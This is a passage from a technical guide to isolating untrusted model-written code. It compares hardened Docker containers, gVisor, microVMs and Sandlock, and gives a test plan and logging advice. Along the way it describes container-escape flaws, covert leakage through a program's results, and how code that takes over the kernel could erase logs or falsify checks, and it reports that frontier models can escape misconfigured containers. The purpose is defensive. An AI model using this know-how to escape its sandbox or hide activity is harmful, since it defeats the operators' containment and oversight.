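| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | `socket` with `AF_ALG` | Nothing before version 29.4.2 |

CVE-2022-0492 shows how layers of defense can overlap. Aqua Security's *New Linux kernel vulnerability escaping containers by abusing cgroups* reports that an attack worked only if both the seccomp filter and AppArmor were off.

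Docker says that its list is far from complete and applies only to containers without `--privileged` or extra capabilities. It also argues that the defaults probably stop unknown flaws as well as they stop known ones. The list can't support that claim, because it mainly records successes that somebody noticed. Copy Fail was still unknown at the time, and the defaults did not stop it.

The 40-call profile allows none of the calls named in the table, so it would have blocked even the three flaws that the defaults let through. But these are past flaws in seldom-used parts of the kernel, where a short list of allowed calls works best.

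### Flaws in the container runtime

The container runtime can leave a gap in the container even if the kernel works perfectly. When runc begins setting up a container, it has the host's view of the files and usually root privileges. It then builds the container's restricted view step by step and starts the program. If runc leaves something behind or protects the wrong file, the gap is there from the start.

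Rashidi attributes CVE-2024-21626 to a leaked file descriptor that referred to a folder on the host. A descriptor keeps pointing to its original folder even after the process gets a new top folder, so the container's separate folder tree did not apply to it. A specially prepared container could use the descriptor to reach the host's files. Closing every leftover descriptor before the program starts fixes this kind of flaw.

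Two settings in the test job would have reduced the risk. The harness chooses the image and all the options, so the model can't prepare the container. If program 421 had obtained the descriptor anyway, the kernel would still have checked each file's permissions for user 10001, who owns nothing on the host.

In November 2025, runc's developers fixed three more flaws, all high-severity. Docker (2025) included the fixes in Engine 28.5.2 on 5 November and explained that all three flaws bypassed runc's restrictions on writing to files under `/proc`. Some of those files control the whole kernel, so a container that can write to them can take over the host. Rootless mode limits the damage from this kind of flaw because runc then has no root privileges on the host.

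Docker's release notes list six further runc updates between April and November 2026, but only for people who install Docker from static binaries. Those who use Linux packages normally get runc with containerd, in a separate package from Docker Engine, so they can upgrade Docker Engine and still have an old runc. The command `docker version` shows the versions of all three.

Building images carries similar risks. In June 2026, Docker fixed a flaw that let a build frontend switch off seccomp and AppArmor for the container running the build. A frontend is a program that turns a Dockerfile, the recipe for an image, into build steps, and a Dockerfile can specify which frontend to use in a `# syntax=` line. The flaw hardly affects the test job because the research team writes its own Dockerfile. A coding agent that writes Dockerfiles could choose a malicious frontend, so its harness should reject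 any `# syntax=` line that names a frontend the team hasn't approved.

Attackers can also target the harness. Rashidi lists two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed. Before the user had agreed to trust a project, one could let the project's code run and the other could leak API keys. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a new category for coding agents, contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. An agent that runs outside the sandbox therefore needs security updates as urgently as Docker does.

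### Can models find these gaps themselves?

Counts of the kernel flaws behind each system call, such as those Ghavamnia and colleagues made with Confine, show what a filter could block, but not whether a model can escape a container. SandboxEscapeBench, one of the benchmarks in Rashidi's survey, tests whether models can escape from containers with deliberate weaknesses of known kinds: wrong settings, excessive privileges, kernel flaws and mistakes in the software that manages containers. Capable frontier models could find and exploit these weaknesses.

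The result is a warning to anyone who runs model-written code on an unpatched or carelessly configured host. It is weaker evidence about a hardened, up-to-date host, because the researchers deliberately introduced weaknesses that were already known. It also means operators can't count on a long delay between a flaw being published and model-written code exploiting it.

### What to change first

When a new kernel flaw becomes public, the operator can act in several places. For Copy Fail, the choices were these:

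| Change | What it takes | What it protects | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop running untrusted code | Nothing | The whole host, from that code | The job has to wait |
| Turn off the kernel's `AF_ALG` modules | A configuration file and, if the modules are already loaded, unloading them | The whole host | Impossible if they are built into the kernel |
| Use a stricter seccomp profile | A new file and new containers | Containers started with it | Programs outside those containers |
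| Upgrade Docker Engine | A restart of the Docker service, and new containers | Containers with default settings | `socketcall`, on hosts without AppArmor or SELinux |
| Update the kernel | A reboot | The whole host | Depends on when the distribution publishes it |

Only the kernel update removes the flaw. It is also usually the slowest response, because the distribution has to prepare it and the operator has to reboot the machine. The old kernel keeps running until the reboot, even after the new package is installed. `uname -r` shows which kernel is running.

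Docker argues that the container runtime is often the fastest place to respond, and says that for several days it was the only place where users could do anything about Copy Fail without waiting for a new kernel. The general argument is sound, but the claim about Copy Fail is overstated, because Docker's own advice includes turning off the kernel modules. According to sam's message, this doesn't work on some common enterprise kernels, which have the code built in. Operators who could write a seccomp rule also didn't have to wait for Docker.

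An engine upgrade doesn't change the seccomp filter of a container that is already running or that uses a custom profile. The hardened command specifies a custom profile, so the team has to edit that file whenever Docker changes its defaults for security reasons. The new AppArmor rules do apply to the test containers, because these use the `docker-default` profile.

Unlike most services, the test job can stop while the team assesses a newly announced kernel flaw. The team can check whether any of the 40 permitted calls leads to the flawed code. If none does, as with Copy Fail, the job can continue and the kernel update can wait for the next planned reboot. If one does, or if the announcement doesn't make it clear, the job should wait for the repaired kernel. A company whose customers run code on its servers all day can't easily pause, so it needs a tested way to replace its hosts quickly.

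Routine updates matter as much as the emergencies. Between 25 March and 24 November 2026, Docker published 24 versions of its engine. The release notes for 15 of them, about one every two and a half weeks, have a section on security. Many of the fixes concern features that the test job doesn't use, such as networks that span several machines, but checking whether a fix is relevant takes longer than installing the update.

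Updates sometimes introduce new faults. Docker 29.5.1 repaired `docker cp` but broke it for some containers, and Docker corrected this two days later. Version 29.7.0 made some image downloads fail, and a fix for one of the causes came the next day. The team should therefore run its reference programs on an updated host before starting the 1,000 test programs there.

Fast patching helps only after someone has reported a flaw. Copy Fail had no patch for about nine years. During that time, a container could avoid it only if its seccomp filter happened to block `AF_ALG` sockets. A virtual machine with its own kernel would have kept the altered files away from the host.

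## When is a stronger boundary than a container worth its cost?

A hardened container is enough if the operator can accept that one flaw in the host's kernel may let a program take over the whole machine. If not, the operator can put another layer between the program and that kernel. gVisor handles the program's system calls in an ordinary process. A microVM, a small virtual machine built to start quickly, gives each workload its own kernel. Sandlock instead runs programs on the host's kernel without a container, mainly to save time.

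### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor, which Google developed, can replace runc as Docker's container runtime. Its main part is the Sentry, a process written in the Go language that does the work of a kernel. When program 421 opens its input file, this happens:

1. Python makes the `openat` call, and gVisor redirects it to the Sentry before the host's kernel can carry it out.
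2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own view of the container's files.
3. The Sentry can't open files on the host, so it asks the Gofer, a separate process that controls access to them.
4. The Gofer opens the file and may pass the Sentry a file descriptor for it.
5. The Sentry returns a number to Python, as any kernel would.

The Sentry still needs the host's kernel, for example to obtain memory. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) found that the Sentry's seccomp filter permitted 53 host calls, or 68 if gVisor used the host's networking code. The test job's profile permits only 40, but program 421 can make those calls itself, with any arguments. Under gVisor, it can't directly control the calls that the Sentry makes, according to gVisor's documentation.

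To reach the host, hostile code has to take over the Sentry through a flaw and then get past the filter and namespaces around it. gVisor (2019) describes the design aim as "no single vulnerability should compromise the host". gVisor's *Security Model* describes one exception, a flaw that a program could exploit just by running on the processor, without making any particular system call. It affected the Xen hypervisor too, so a virtual machine would not necessarily have helped.

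gVisor also supports fewer programs than Docker does. In November 2019 the Sentry handled 237 of about 350 system calls. That number has probably grown since, but the research team should run its reference programs under gVisor before trusting any results from it.

### MicroVMs: a second Linux kernel

Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, runs each microVM as a process on the host. It relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that uses processor features to run virtual machines. Program 421's `openat` call goes to the guest kernel, which serves only this microVM. The guest kernel finds the file on its virtual disk, which is one large file on the host. Firecracker reads blocks from that file and never opens `input.csv` by name.

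Firecracker emulates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. A helper program drops privileges before Firecracker starts, and a seccomp filter limits Firecracker to 36 host system calls.

Kata Containers applies the same idea to ordinary container images by running each container, or each group of containers under Kubernetes, in its own virtual machine. An operator can keep most of the hardened command and change the runtime. gVisor and Kata each have a setting that controls whether a custom seccomp profile applies inside the sandbox, so the operator has to check it after switching.

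A program that takes over the guest kernel controls the microVM but not the host. To reach the host, it needs either a flaw in the software that emulates the devices and a way past that software's own restrictions, or a flaw in KVM. KVM is part of the host's kernel, so one flaw there might be enough. Moore and Zenla (2025) object in *Goldilocks Isolation* that any system built on KVM still trusts the whole host kernel, and they cite attacks in which Kata and Firecracker forwarded harmful operations to it. They work for Edera, which sells a rival product based on Xen. Their objection is correct, but a program in a microVM can directly reach much less of the host's kernel than one in a container can.

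### Sandlock: no container and no second kernel

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for developers' own computers, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Before a command starts, Sandlock uses Landlock to set which folders and network ports the command can access, then adds a seccomp filter. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later, but not root, a container image or cgroups. It can also hold a command's file changes until the user accepts or discards them, which is useful when an agent works on a real project.

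Hostile code can escape Sandlock through a single exploitable flaw in the host's kernel, just as it can escape a container. A flaw in Sandlock's supervisor could also expose the account of the user who started it, including any access keys there. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden folder, and Sandlock gave the intended result each time. They did not test kernel exploits, which Sandlock's threat model excludes.

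Its memory limit is also weaker than a container's, because the supervisor adds up the memory that a program requests, and this total misses some kinds of growth. Wang and Zheng recommend cgroups against programs that deliberately exhaust memory, and a microVM for hostile code from several customers.

### Two attacks on two kinds of sandbox

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) tested three copies of a coding agent, one in Kata, one in NVIDIA's OpenShell, and one in OpenShell inside Kata. OpenShell combines Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy but shares the host's kernel. The testers tried to send each agent's environment variables to another machine, and then tried Copy Fail.

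| Attack | Kata alone | OpenShell alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to another machine | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy Fail | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat sells the Kata product in this test, but both results are consistent with how the tools are designed. A virtual machine does not restrict its network traffic unless somebody configures it to, and the Kata copy had an open network. Removing the network would have stopped that attack, even without OpenShell.

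OpenShell failed against Copy Fail because its filter allowed the kernel's encryption sockets. Red Hat says blocking them would break encryption libraries, but Docker's default filter has refused direct requests for these sockets since May 2026, so most containers can evidently do without them. A better filter could also have stopped this attack, but a separate kernel protected the host's files without anyone having to know which sockets to block.

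### The outputs that leak as before

Under any of these designs, program 421 can still leak data through its JSON result, exit status and run time, so the limits on those outputs remain necessary.

The hardware is also still shared. *Security Model* warns that programs may be able to exploit hardware side channels whether they run natively, in gVisor or in a virtual machine. gVisor's *Resource Model* adds that several sandboxes can share the host memory that holds a file, which makes timing signals possible.

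A microVM weakens some channels. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured a program that kept allocating memory while up to seven others put load on the same machine. The program slowed down on plain Linux, in a runc container and under gVisor, because the programs competed for locks in the host's kernel. In Firecracker it ran steadily after a slow start, because the guest kernel could reuse memory it already had. The disk channel described earlier still worked between virtual machines, but much more slowly.

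### How much of the host's kernel each design uses

If a second kernel handles most of a program's requests, less of the host kernel's code should run. Anjali and colleagues tested this by recording which lines of the host kernel ran during four kinds of work: calculation, networking, memory allocation and file writing. Each test lasted ten minutes on Linux 5.4.

| Design | Host system calls permitted | Lines of host kernel code that ran |
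|---|---|---|
| No isolation | All of about 350 | 63,163 (7.8%) |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 (9.6%) |
| Linux container | All but 44 | 90,595 (11.2%) |
| gVisor | 53, or 68 with host networking | 91,161 (11.3%) |

gVisor used slightly more of the host's kernel than an ordinary container did, even though the Sentry handles most system calls itself. It still needs the host for memory, files and network packets, and it used KVM in these tests. Firecracker used less than a container but more than a bare process. In the calculation test it ran about 6,000 lines of KVM code, almost none of which the container used.

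The container, gVisor and Firecracker differed far more in how often the code ran. In the memory test, the host's kernel ran its main memory-mapping function over a million times for the container, 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 times for Firecracker.

gVisor may still be safer than a container. The tests recorded the code that harmless programs used, whereas an attacker looks for the most fragile code within reach. A hostile program in a container can try unusual system calls with unusual arguments, but in gVisor it has to get the Sentry to make them. Anjali and colleagues say that their measurements give only a hint about security, and that stronger claims would need a study of all the code a program could reach on each platform. Their results do show that moving work out of the host's kernel doesn't necessarily reduce how much of the kernel's code runs.

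### What the extra protection costs

Published start-up times disagree so much that they even put the systems in a different order:

| System | Wang and Zheng | Moore and Zenla |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | Not tested |
| Docker | About 300 ms (rootless) | 570 ms |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | 680 ms |
| Firecracker | About 100 ms | 2,400 ms |
| Kata | Not listed | 1,900 ms |

Wang and Zheng report benchmarks only for Docker running as root, Sandlock and a bare process, so their other figures are rough guides. In those benchmarks, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start the small program `echo`, based on the median of 20 runs on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U and Linux 6.18.

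*Firecracker*, the paper by the system's developers, claims less than 125 ms from boot to application code with a stripped-down guest kernel, and less than 5 MB of extra memory per container. Moore and Zenla's time for Firecracker is longer, probably mostly because they measured the full start of a container, which includes preparing a full image. Their abstract gives 381 ms for Docker instead of 570 ms.

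Even the slower start-up times add little to the test job. Kata takes 1.9 seconds to start, about 1.3 seconds longer than Docker. Over 1,000 programs, run 16 at a time, that adds about 83 seconds, provided the start-ups don't slow each other down. gVisor adds about seven seconds, while Sandlock would save only about 16 seconds compared with Docker. Sandlock's speed matters much more to a developer who waits for every command.

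Once a program is running, the cost depends on what it does. Anjali and colleagues compared the designs on a ten-core Intel server with early 2020 versions of gVisor and Firecracker:

- Pure calculation ran at about the same speed everywhere.
- A network message took 146 microseconds to make a round trip without isolation, 149 in a container, 319 in gVisor and 371 in Firecracker.
- On a 10-gigabit link, gVisor carried only 0.8 gigabits a second, or 3.0 with the host's networking code. Firecracker matched the unisolated host.
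- gVisor was the slowest at allocating memory, especially in small pieces.
- Firecracker seemed much faster at writing files, but only because it did not force the data onto the disk.

The test programs have no network, so memory and file access matter most. If the team compares running speeds, it should run every program under the same isolation design.

Hardware can be a larger obstacle. Firecracker and Kata normally need the processor's virtualization features, but most rented cloud servers are already virtual machines, and not all of them provide these features. Where they are missing, the alternative is to rent a whole physical machine or use gVisor, which can work without them. In January 2025, Moore and Zenla wrote that Amazon's physical machines started at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for its smallest virtual machine.

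### Do hardened containers suffice?

People who run model-written code disagree about whether it always needs a separate kernel. Wang and Zheng accept a shared kernel on a developer's computer because a slow sandbox hinders the work. A similar argument applies to a server that holds nothing valuable and that the operator can quickly rebuild, since a program that escapes there gains little.

Podala Narasimha rejects the shared kernel for agents that execute generated code, arguing that a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape, and recommends gVisor or Kata instead. Others who want a separate kernel don't think gVisor provides one. Moore and Zenla object that its sandboxes still share the host's kernel and file system, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) also rates gVisor's isolation below Kata's.

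NVIDIA's red team recommends virtualization in addition to its mandatory controls on network access, writes outside the project folder and changes to an agent's configuration files. It considers gVisor better than a fully shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. It also notes that the delay virtualization adds is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

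NVIDIA's order is sensible, because an attacker can use an open network or plant a command in a start-up file without a kernel flaw. But an operator who has already dealt with both risks should not treat virtualization as optional. Copy Fail was exploitable for years before anyone published it, and a second kernel adds less than two minutes to the test job.

### What Docker uses for coding agents

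Docker Sandboxes, Docker's own product for running coding agents, uses microVMs rather than containers as its outer boundary. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that each agent session gets a microVM with its own kernel and Docker daemon.

The main reason to use a stronger boundary is that coding agents often need to build and run containers. Inside an ordinary container, they can do this only with privileged mode or the host's Docker socket. According to Docker, containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon." Inside a microVM, the agent can fully control a Docker daemon that manages nothing on the host.

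Docker wrote its own software to run these microVMs because Firecracker works only on Linux, and many developers use macOS or Windows. The company claims that there is "no tradeoff" and that the microVMs start fast, but its announcement includes no startup times.

Its claim of "no path back to the host" is also too strong. Docker's *Isolation layers* says the usual start command shares the current project folder with the host, so a hostile agent can leave code there for the developer to run later. Docker also warns that the default list of permitted sites includes broad patterns such as `*.googleapis.com`, and that an optional store of shared skill files can let one sandbox influence an agent in another.

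The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, written by an IT team trying the product, still tells developers to review an agent's changes before merging them.

### Choosing a boundary for the test job

For most versions of the test job, hardened containers inside one disposable virtual machine are enough. A program that escapes its container reaches a machine that holds only the test files. The team rents a virtual machine, copies in the image, the programs and the input files, runs the hardened command 1,000 times, collects the results and deletes the machine. This takes one extra boot and needs no special hardware.

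That protection depends on three things outside the virtual machine:

- The correct answers and the scoring program stay on another computer, which treats every result as hostile.
- The cloud provider's firewall blocks the machine's outgoing connections, since a program that controls the kernel can undo `--network none`.
- The machine has no cloud access keys and no permission to request any.

The programs still share a kernel, so if program 421 escapes, it could falsify the results of every program after it. Splitting the job among ten virtual machines would limit the damage to 100 results. If the results will decide something important, such as which model a company buys, the team should run each program in its own microVM, or in gVisor if the server can't run microVMs.

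Code from customers who don't trust each other should not share a kernel. Anjali and colleagues report that, for small customer programs in 2018, Amazon ran containers inside separate virtual machines for each customer, whereas Microsoft's Azure ran different customers' containers on one kernel. A kernel flaw could therefore expose one customer to another on Azure but not on Amazon's service.

Some jobs should not share a physical machine with other customers. If the chosen program has to process real medical records, the team should rent a whole server for that run, so that no other customer's virtual machine can pick up information leaked through shared hardware. The server costs $4 an hour, which is a small expense.

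## How can an operator test that the sandbox holds?

The hardened command lists the restrictions the operator asked for, but the host may not enforce all of them. Rootless Docker can ignore the memory limit, and a host without AppArmor runs the same command without an error. The operator has to test the restrictions by running programs that try the forbidden actions and checking that those actions fail.

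The seccomp filter can also be missing without the operator noticing. According to Docker, seccomp works only if Docker was built with it and the host's kernel has `CONFIG_SECCOMP` enabled. On a kernel without it, Docker refuses to start a container with a custom profile, but it starts one that relies on the default profile and only writes a warning to the daemon's log. Somebody may also have added `--security-opt seccomp=unconfined` while debugging and never removed it. `docker inspect` doesn't confirm that the filter is active, because it mostly reports the options that the daemon received.

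Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues found that frontier models can reliably break out of containers with common misconfigurations (*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, the SandboxEscapeBench study, 2026).

### SandboxEval and the Dyff framework

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) built the *SandboxEval* test suite for people who run model-written code, after noticing researchers running such code directly on their laptops. Each of its 51 handwritten Python tests attempts one thing that malicious code might do on a Linux machine.

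They tried the suite on Dyff, their institute's open-source framework for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code on Kubernetes under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with limits on resources and running time. The code gets read-only copies of the data, and network rules block everything except a few addresses that Kubernetes needs.

| What the tests attempt | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
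| Learn about the system (processor, environment variables, other processes) | 10 | 7 succeeded; sensors, other users and other processes stayed hidden |
| Find and list folders | 6 | Succeeded |
| Read files' owners, permissions and sizes | 3 | Succeeded |
| Create, move, copy or delete files | 7 | Possible only in `/tmp` and `/proc` |
| Read, write or execute files | 6 | Reading worked in most system folders, writing only in `/tmp` and `/proc` |
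| Change files' owners or permissions | 4 | Failed in the system folders |
| Communicate with outside machines (web, email, cloud storage) | 8 | All failed |
| Do damage (exhaust the disk, become root, shut down the system) | 7 | All failed |

The most useful finding was that the code could read environment variables containing keys, IP addresses and SHA-256 hashes, which prompted the team to review whether the container needed them. Some may have been harmless, since official Python images have long set a variable called `GPG_KEY`, which holds only the fingerprint of a public key, and Kubernetes gives containers the addresses of its services. Most of the other information the code could read described the container itself and was little help in escaping from it.

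The file counts are harder to interpret. A search ten folders deep found 5,901 writable files but only 527 readable ones, and Rabin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

On a research laptop, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. These results show how exposed a laptop is and confirm that the tests work, so the failure of the same attempts on Dyff is evidence that Dyff blocks them.

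The evidence from other tests is weaker because Rabin and colleagues avoided doing real damage. They checked whether the code had permission to change a file instead of changing it, and they took a blocked connection as a sign that a flood of web requests would also fail. They acknowledge that such substitutes only indicate a risk. They also counted a test as "denied" if it didn't return the expected result, whatever the reason, so a test that failed because of a bug would count as a success for the sandbox. The sensor test may have failed only because gVisor has no fan or battery to report.

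A hand-written suite contains only the attacks its authors thought of. None of the 51 tests opens an `AF_ALG` or `AF_VSOCK` socket or measures a covert channel, so the suite would not have revealed Copy Fail on an ordinary Docker host. Rabin and colleagues say that the suite doesn't cover every kind of attack, and that other platforms or programming languages might give different results.

They also asked three versions of Code Llama, a family of code-writing models, to produce more tests. On average, only 16% of the output was valid Python. Removing the explanations mixed into the code raised this to 40%, but most of those tests still didn't run properly. Today's models are far better at this, but someone still has to check that each test attempts what it should.

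### A test plan for the 1,000 programs

Several layers of the sandbox can refuse the same action, and the first refusal hides whether the others work. Under the 40-call profile, for example, a program fails at `socket`, before the kernel looks for a route. That failure doesn't show whether `--network none` is in force. The team should therefore run each test in three settings:

1. In a privileged container with a network, on a disposable virtual machine that holds nothing of value. The forbidden actions should succeed here. If one fails, the test is broken.
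2. With the hardened command, but with Docker's default seccomp profile instead of the custom one. This tests the container and the network setting.
3. With the exact hardened command. This tests the custom filter and confirms that harmless programs still run.

The table gives the expected results for the second and third settings.

| Action | Docker's default filter | The 40-call filter |
|---|---|---|
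| Read `/data/input.csv`, import the permitted libraries, print a JSON result | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Create a small file in `/tmp` and read it back | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Create a file in `/usr/local` or `/data` | Error 30, read-only file system | Error 30 |
| Read `/etc/shadow`, the image's password file | Error 13, permission denied | Error 13 |
| Write 65 MB to `/tmp` | Error 28, no space left | Error 28 |
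| Connect to a server that the team runs elsewhere, by its address | Error 101, network is unreachable | Error 1, operation not permitted |
| Create an `AF_ALG` or `AF_VSOCK` socket | Error 1 from the filter, or 13 from AppArmor or SELinux | Error 1 |
| Create a user namespace with `unshare` | Error 1 | Error 1 |
| Start child processes, one after another | Error 11 once the container has 128 processes | Error 1 at the first attempt |
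| Fill 600 MB of memory | The kernel kills the program, exit status 137 | The same |
| Loop forever | The harness kills the container after 60 seconds, exit status 137 | The same |
| Print 2 MB | The harness stops reading after 1 MB and rejects the result | The same |

The tests should compare error numbers, because Python raises the same `PermissionError` for errors 1 and 13. If a socket call fails with error 97 ("address family not supported") and the profile doesn't return that number itself, the test should count as failed. The call got past both the filter and the Linux security module, and failed only because this kernel doesn't have the family. It might succeed in the same container on another host.

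Error 1 is ambiguous too, since the kernel also returns it when a process lacks a capability. To tell these cases apart, the team can set `defaultErrnoRet` to an unusual number such as 99 in a test copy of the custom profile. If a call then fails with 99, the filter refused it. The Linux man page *seccomp(2)* uses the same number in a demonstration, where a filter blocks the command `whoami` and the user sees the odd message "Cannot assign requested address".

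The memory test has to write to the memory it requests, for example with `b"x" * (600 * 1024**2)`, because the kernel counts only memory that a program has used. If the program exits with status 137, the kernel or the harness could have killed it. The test should run without `--rm` so that the team can check `State.OOMKilled` with `docker inspect` before deleting the container. If the program allocates 600 MB and exits normally, the host is ignoring the memory limit.

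To check that the host is unchanged, the team takes the same measurements before and after the tests:

- hashes of the files in the job folder, the harness's folder and the host's system folders
- the containers and volumes that Docker lists, and any processes that belong to user 10001
- the free space on the disk

The team should also put a file containing a unique marker on the host, outside the mounted folder, and let every user read it. One of the test programs then searches everything it can open for the marker. File permissions don't block access to the file, so if the program can't find the marker, the container's separate folder tree is keeping the file out of reach.

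Hashing reads a file through the page cache, so it would also catch an alteration like Copy Fail's while the altered copy is still in memory. However, a program that had taken over the kernel could falsify the hashes. For an important job, the team can shut down the virtual machine and check its disk from another machine.

Running the whole plan takes a few minutes. The team should repeat it on every new host and after every change to the kernel, Docker, the image or the profile.

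### Checking the settings from inside a process

Any Python program in the container can read the kernel's description of its own process in the text file `/proc/self/status`. Other files in the container describe the network and, on hosts with cgroups v2, the resource limits.

| Where to look | With the hardened command | In an ordinary Docker container |
|---|---|---|
| `Uid` | 10001, four times | 0, four times |
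| `CapEff` and `CapBnd`, the active capabilities and the bounding set | Sixteen zeros | `00000000a80425fb`, the 14 default capabilities |
| `NoNewPrivs` | 1 | 0 |
| `Seccomp` | 2, a filter is in force | 2, or 0 if somebody turned the filter off |
| `/sys/class/net` | `lo` | `lo` and `eth0` |
| `/sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max` | 536870912 | `max` |
| `/sys/fs/cgroup/pids.max` | 128 | `max` or a much larger number |

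`CapBnd` matters because no test run by user 10001 can show whether `--cap-drop ALL` worked. An ordinary user fails at privileged actions anyway.

The trusted launcher described earlier, which starts before the model's code, can make these checks on every run:

```
import os

wanted = {
    "Uid": "10001\t10001\t10001\t10001",
    "CapEff": "0" * 16,
    "CapBnd": "0" * 16,
    "NoNewPrivs": "1",
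    "Seccomp": "2",
}
with open("/proc/self/status") as f:
    status = dict(line.split(":", 1) for line in f)

for name, value in wanted.items():
    if status[name].strip() != value:
        raise SystemExit(f"sandbox check failed: {name}")
if os.listdir("/sys/class/net") != ["lo"]:
    raise SystemExit("sandbox check failed: network")
```

If a check fails, program 421 never starts. The last check needs an exception on hosts that add inactive tunnel interfaces, such as `tunl0`, to every new network namespace. The harness can read the same status file from the host, using the container's process number there, so it doesn't have to rely on the container's output.

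`Seccomp: 2` shows that the process has a filter but doesn't identify it. The value is the same for Docker's default profile, the 40-call profile and a filter that allows everything. Since Linux 4.4, a privileged program on the host can extract the filter's instructions through the debugging interface `ptrace`, but it is easier to try a few calls that only the 40-call profile refuses. Under gVisor, the Sentry supplies the `Seccomp` value, so it doesn't describe the filter that protects the host.

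### What the kernel logs

The kernel can write an entry to its audit log when a filter acts on a call. Whether it does so depends on the filter's verdict:

| Verdict | Does the kernel log the call? |
|---|---|
| `ALLOW` | Never |
| `LOG` | Yes, and then it runs the call |
| `KILL_PROCESS`, `KILL_THREAD` | Yes |
| `ERRNO`, `TRAP`, `TRACE`, `USER_NOTIF` | Only if the filter asked for logging when the runtime installed it |

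An administrator can switch off any of these entries through the file `/proc/sys/kernel/seccomp/actions_logged`, which by default permits all of them. `ALLOW` can't be added to that file.

The test job's seccomp profile refuses calls with `ERRNO`, so by default the refusals are not logged. To log them, the team has to add `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_LOG` to the profile's `flags` entry. runc then turns on logging through libseccomp. If that fails, runc returns an error (in *seccomp_linux.go*) instead of continuing without a log.

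Operators should rely on the flag to get these entries. The Linux man-pages also describe having the kernel's audit system follow the process, but a kernel patch by Hicks removed this method for verdicts such as `ERRNO`.

A log entry contains the call's number, the process number, the user and the executable. It normally doesn't contain the arguments, so a refused `socket` call appears as number 41 without the address family. The small program *seccomp_logging.c* (Kerrisk, 2025) makes two harmless calls under a `LOG` filter and includes the `ausearch` command that finds them in the log. For the test job, the command is `ausearch -m SECCOMP -ui 10001 --start recent`. All 1,000 programs run as user 10001, so the harness also has to save each container's host process number to match entries to programs.

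### What to record, and what a quiet log leaves out

Reference programs that do the task honestly show what normal looks like. The harness can then compare each of the 1,000 programs with them.

| Record | Common harmless cause | Reason to look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Refused system calls | A library tries an optional call when it starts | A call that no reference program makes, such as `socket` or `ptrace` |
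| Kills by the kernel or the harness | Inefficient code | Many programs that stop just short of a limit |
| Size of the result | Longer numbers | Thousands of bytes where two numbers would do |
| Size of the other output | An error message | A megabyte of apparently random text |
| Run time | A slow algorithm | Long waits with almost no processor use |

An unusual value is a reason to read the program, though the explanation is usually mundane. For example, a model trained on many web applications may write code that tries to open a connection when the task doesn't need one. The team should look at refused calls even when the result is correct, because a hostile program can do its task properly and also try something else.

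A log without refusals is weak evidence that nothing happened. Program 421 can hide stolen data in its JSON result using only `openat`, `read` and `write`, which the kernel never logs because the filter allows them. The kernel also writes no seccomp entry when another layer blocks the call, for example when a program tries to write to the read-only file system. An attack that exploits a flaw through a permitted call leaves no entry either, and a program that has taken over the kernel can erase existing entries. Sending the log to another machine as it grows protects the entries written before the takeover.

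The kernel can also drop audit messages when there are too many, because it limits how many it holds. A program that makes thousands of refused calls might therefore hide one that matters, so a high number of refusals is worth an alarm.

A log may be empty because logging is off. Before each job, the harness should run a program that makes one forbidden system call and check that the log records it. If the entry is missing, an empty log from the runs that follow doesn't show that they made no forbidden calls.

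### Why test results rarely show which design is safer

Rashidi searched 39 papers on execution security for coding agents, published from 2023 to 2026, for comparisons that would show an operator which sandbox stops more attacks. Five of the papers propose or evaluate ways to isolate an agent, and six propose finer controls on what it may do. None of the eleven compares its method with one from the other group on a shared benchmark.

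Most of the defences were tested against attacks written by their own developers. One sandbox, which can undo an agent's actions, intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in its developer's evaluation. Open Agent Passport, an access-control system, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. These two perfect scores can't be compared because they come from different attacks, and a design that stops 80% of difficult attacks may well be safer than one that stops all of an easy set.

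Rashidi's evidence is limited because one person sorted the papers and the search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed relevant comparisons. Of the five isolation papers, one is mainly about how a person takes over from an agent, and another about how quickly a sandbox can return to an earlier state. The review therefore offers little evidence on how containers compare with microVMs. On that question, Red Hat tested Kata and OpenShell with the same attacks, but it used only two.

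Rashidi proposes testing several isolation and access-control designs against the same weaknesses, taken from SandboxEscapeBench or RedCode, a benchmark of risky code. This would show whether isolation and access control can replace each other or work better together. A fair comparison would also have to measure how many harmless programs still run, because a sandbox could stop every attack by refusing to run anything.

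For now, the case for a stronger boundary rests mainly on its design, such as how many separate flaws an attacker would need to exploit. The team can run its own test plan on each sandbox it is considering, after adjusting the expected errors, and reject any that fails. But a hardened container and a microVM without a network should both pass, because they differ mainly in what happens when somebody exploits an unknown flaw in the host's kernel, which a test plan can't include.
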